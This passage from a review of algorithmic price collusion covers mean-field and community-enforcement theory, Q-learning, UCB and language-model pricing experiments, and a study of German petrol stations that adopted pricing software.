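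Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019) show in *Discrete Mean Field Games* that equilibria based on retaliation can disappear when the number of players becomes infinite. One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a share M of the players cooperates in a round, each cooperator earns 2M and each defector earns 1 + 2M, so everyone earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Suppose all players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever.

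In a finite game, a lone defector among N players earns 3 − 2/N once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is better if

δ ≥ (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)),

which is 0.44 for ten players and never more than 0.5. A larger finite population therefore barely weakens the threat. In the mean-field limit, however, one defector leaves M unchanged. The others keep cooperating, and the defector earns 3 in every round instead of 2. Only universal defection remains an equilibrium.

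The difference arises because players in the finite game know the state of the whole population and respond to the smallest change in it. Doncel and colleagues prove that if players can respond only to their own state and the time, the equilibria of large finite games do approach those of the mean-field game. Perepelitsa's sellers have slightly more information, because each also sees the price of every rival it meets.

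### Punishment by strangers

That information can be enough for collective punishment, which economists call community enforcement. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that players who meet at random and cannot recognise one another can still sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates until an opponent defects, then defects against everyone. Each new defector causes later opponents to start defecting too, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until most of the population is defecting.

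The table shows how patient a seller must be for a first price cut to be unprofitable in the two-price market, assuming that every seller plays in every round.

| Number of sellers | Only the victim retaliates | Everyone who meets a low price passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

Among 1,000 sellers, low prices reach half the population in about ten rounds. Fudenberg and Takahashi argue that agents in a large population can ignore their influence on others, but if the agents are patient and punish in this way, the population must be very large for this to hold.

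Community enforcement also requires sellers who have met a low price to charge a low price themselves. A very patient seller might prefer to stay at 1.67 and sell nothing for a round to slow the spread. Kandori excludes this by assuming that cooperating against a defector lowers a player's payoff enough. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that cooperation is possible without this assumption. In one version, players use a public random signal to decide when to stop punishing. This also lets them recover from mistakes, whereas under Kandori's strategy a single mistaken price cut would eventually end high prices permanently.

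The mean-field limit also removes this kind of punishment, because a price cut that starts with one seller never reaches a positive share of an infinite population in finite time, however fast it spreads.

Price cuts also spread from seller to seller under forgetful fictitious play, but they shrink at each step. If a seller in the linear market meets a price 0.59 lower than usual, it lowers its forecast and then its own prices. Its cuts over all later rounds add up to about 0.21, or 35% of 0.59. The rivals that see those cuts lower their prices by a total of 0.07, and the rivals they meet then lower theirs by 0.03. These totals are the same for every retention factor below 1, because a shorter memory makes the reaction faster but not larger. In a large population, these later cuts would barely affect the seller that made the original one.

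A Q-learning seller with one round of state memory could follow Kandori's strategy. It would charge 1.67 only if both it and its last rival had charged 1.67 in the previous round, so once it had charged a low price, it would charge 0.77 from then on. No pricing experiment appears to have tested whether such sellers would learn this strategy among strangers.

### Adding sellers to the same market

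Adding sellers who all still compete with one another every round is a milder change. Each seller's share of the joint profit shrinks, so undercutting becomes more tempting. In the logit market, if sellers respond to a price cut by charging the Nash price forever, the patience needed to sustain the joint-profit price rises from about 0.4 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four. The Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues have a patience of 0.95, so in theory four of them could collude fully.

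The algorithms' average profit index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, even though punishments lasted longer and were generally harsher in the larger markets. Part of the fall probably comes from incomplete learning, because each algorithm's table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and lowered their learning rate, the index rose to about 0.75.

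They also let one seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The index fell below 0.60, and many price cuts became profitable. The sellers all played best responses to one another in fewer than 10% of sessions, even in the states they visited. This change hindered collusion more than any other change to the market they describe. The result suggests that unstable competition matters as well as the number of sellers, although the algorithms again had larger tables to fill.

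High prices among UCB sellers are more fragile. In a market with linear demand, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found that they disappeared as the number of sellers increased from two to ten. A larger group is probably less likely to keep trying the same prices at the same time. The joint price rises in Cho and Williams's two-firm market would face a similar obstacle if more firms had to raise prices together.

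Prices set by language models do not clearly fall as the number of sellers grows. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues gave several Gemini models full price histories in their winner-takes-all market. Two models averaged 0.322, three ended at an average market price of 0.26, and four ended at 0.36, the maximum. With three or four sellers, the highest equilibrium price is 0.113, because each seller gets a smaller share of a tie and gains more by undercutting. Three-seller markets that mixed these models with others that chose probabilities from summaries ended between 0.112 and 0.118.

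The figure for two sellers comes from five runs, but each larger market had a single run of 300 rounds. Bichler and colleagues warn that these runs do not estimate the effect of market size. In the four-seller run, attempts to raise prices failed until round 74, when all four models settled at the maximum price. In the three-seller run, prices repeatedly fell towards the competitive level and jumped back up.

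*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides much more data on four-seller markets. It used the cheapest models from four providers in the logit market, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Each model received all four prices from the last 20 rounds. The Nash price in this market is 1.33, and the joint-profit price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
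| Four Claude models | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini models | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek models | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT models | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The index for GPT is negative because these sellers' prices drifted so far above the joint-profit level that they lost too many buyers, not because the sellers competed. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, prices stuck at their starting level of 3.00.

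Markets that mixed different models were not generally more competitive. Their average index was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the markets with one model of each kind were significantly less profitable than the average single-model market, and half of their runs ended near the Nash price.

Retaliation does not seem to explain most of the high prices in Lee's study. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices stayed high largely because the models stopped changing them. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it usually charged slightly more and earned less, but didn't cut its price enough to close the gap.

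The evidence that extra sellers lower prices is therefore strong only for some algorithms. The Q-learning figures come from 1,000 sessions for each market size and the UCB figures from ten runs, while the contrary language-model results come from single runs. Lee did not vary the number of sellers, so the study shows that four language models can keep prices high but not whether two would keep them higher. None of these markets has more than ten sellers, and the sellers compete in every round, so the experiments test the effect of the number of rivals but not of random matching.

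### Matching sellers that trained apart

In the re-matching tests described earlier, Q-learning sellers at first lost most of their extra profit when they met new partners. Similarly, *Robust algorithmic collusion* (2022), by Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn, found that collusion broke down outside the algorithms' training environment and prices fell to the one-round Nash level. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner cite this result as evidence against the idea that firms could train algorithms offline and then have them collude in a different market.

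Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion could survive a move to new rivals if they restricted the algorithms to a smaller set of strategies. A restricted algorithm cannot adapt as closely to one rival's peculiarities, so more of what it learns carries over to others. Firms that chose similar restrictions could therefore make their algorithms better at colluding with rivals they had not trained against.

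Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let algorithms adapt to new partners in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning sellers in 500 pairs and grouped them by their profits with their training partners and against a rival that played a best response to them. They combined each group with a fast, medium or slow learning rate and matched sellers only with rivals they had not trained with. They then calculated which combination of group and learning rate a firm would choose if it expected its rival to choose in its own interest.

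Without further learning, two sellers that had trained apart could earn less than the competitive profit. If they kept learning for 10,000 rounds and both had production costs of 1, their profit index was about 0.7 in one equilibrium and about 0.5 in another, in which firms randomised between combinations. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 0.8 with little or no further learning. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months, so separately trained sellers could recover much of their profit soon enough to matter commercially.

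The recovery depends on what firms expect of each other. Luo and colleagues gave some sellers high initial profit estimates, as if they expected the rival to cooperate, and gave others lower ones. Collusion was weaker when firms could also choose sellers with the lower estimates. When the matches lasted only 3,000 rounds, firms favoured sellers that were harder to exploit from the start, and collusion fell again.

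Different production costs had a larger effect. With costs of 1 and 0.8, high prices did not last, because the lower-cost firm did best by choosing a fairly competitive algorithm that learned slowly. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit index of 0.76 even when one firm's cost was half the other's, but they gave both firms' algorithms the same learning settings. Letting each firm choose its own settings therefore removed collusion that had seemed robust to cost differences.

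Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats among the trained pairs, meaning threats that a seller would gain from carrying out. This agrees with the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which most sellers could profit by departing from the high price for long enough.

All these matches keep the new partners together for thousands of rounds, but a seller in the population model soon meets someone else, so it could not relearn how one particular rival responds. The pair of prices in its state memory would also come from its previous meeting, usually with a different rival, and would contain little information about the next rival. The price index of 0.13 that the audit found immediately after re-matching is therefore a better guide to the initial effect of random matching than the level after months of adaptation. Sellers that kept learning from many partners might move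 away from 0.13 in either direction, and no published experiment appears to have tracked such sellers.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Unlike a seller in the population model, a petrol station competes with the same few neighbours for years. In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened when German stations began to use pricing software. The stations must report their price changes to a central database, which gave the researchers detailed price histories. The software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations had adopted it.

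The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations might also have adopted the software for reasons related to their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt.

In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had, as Lee also notes. The rise did not begin until about a year after both had adopted, and a 2020 working-paper version of the study put it at about 28%. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors.

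The result for stations without competitors makes it less likely that the software only estimated demand better or reduced costs, since those benefits should have raised their margins too. The long delay and the need for both stations to adopt the software fit algorithms that gradually learn to respond to each other. Fictitious play does not predict this pattern. If two stations in a market with linear or logit demand started near the Nash price, fictitious play would not lead them to raise prices a year later, whatever their retention factor.

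The study cannot establish that the algorithms learned to punish price cuts. Wu and Zeevi's simulations suggest that slow, correlated errors in estimating demand could also produce price increases that occur only when both stations use software. The researchers could not inspect the algorithms and had to infer even the adoption dates from prices.

According to Lee's review of the evidence, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found in 2023 that prices rose for all sellers even when only some used faster pricing technology. A fast seller can respond to a slower rival's price before the rival can change it again, so neither has to spend many months learning how the other behaves.

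Data on margins before and after a station changes its software could help separate these explanations. If high margins depend on responses that two algorithms learned together, margins should fall when one station replaces its algorithm and recover as the new pair learns. If high margins depend mainly on local market power, replacing the algorithm should matter much less. It would also help to observe how a rival responds when a station cuts its price for an outside reason, such as a fall in its costs, provided that researchers could estimate whether the response made the cut unprofitable.
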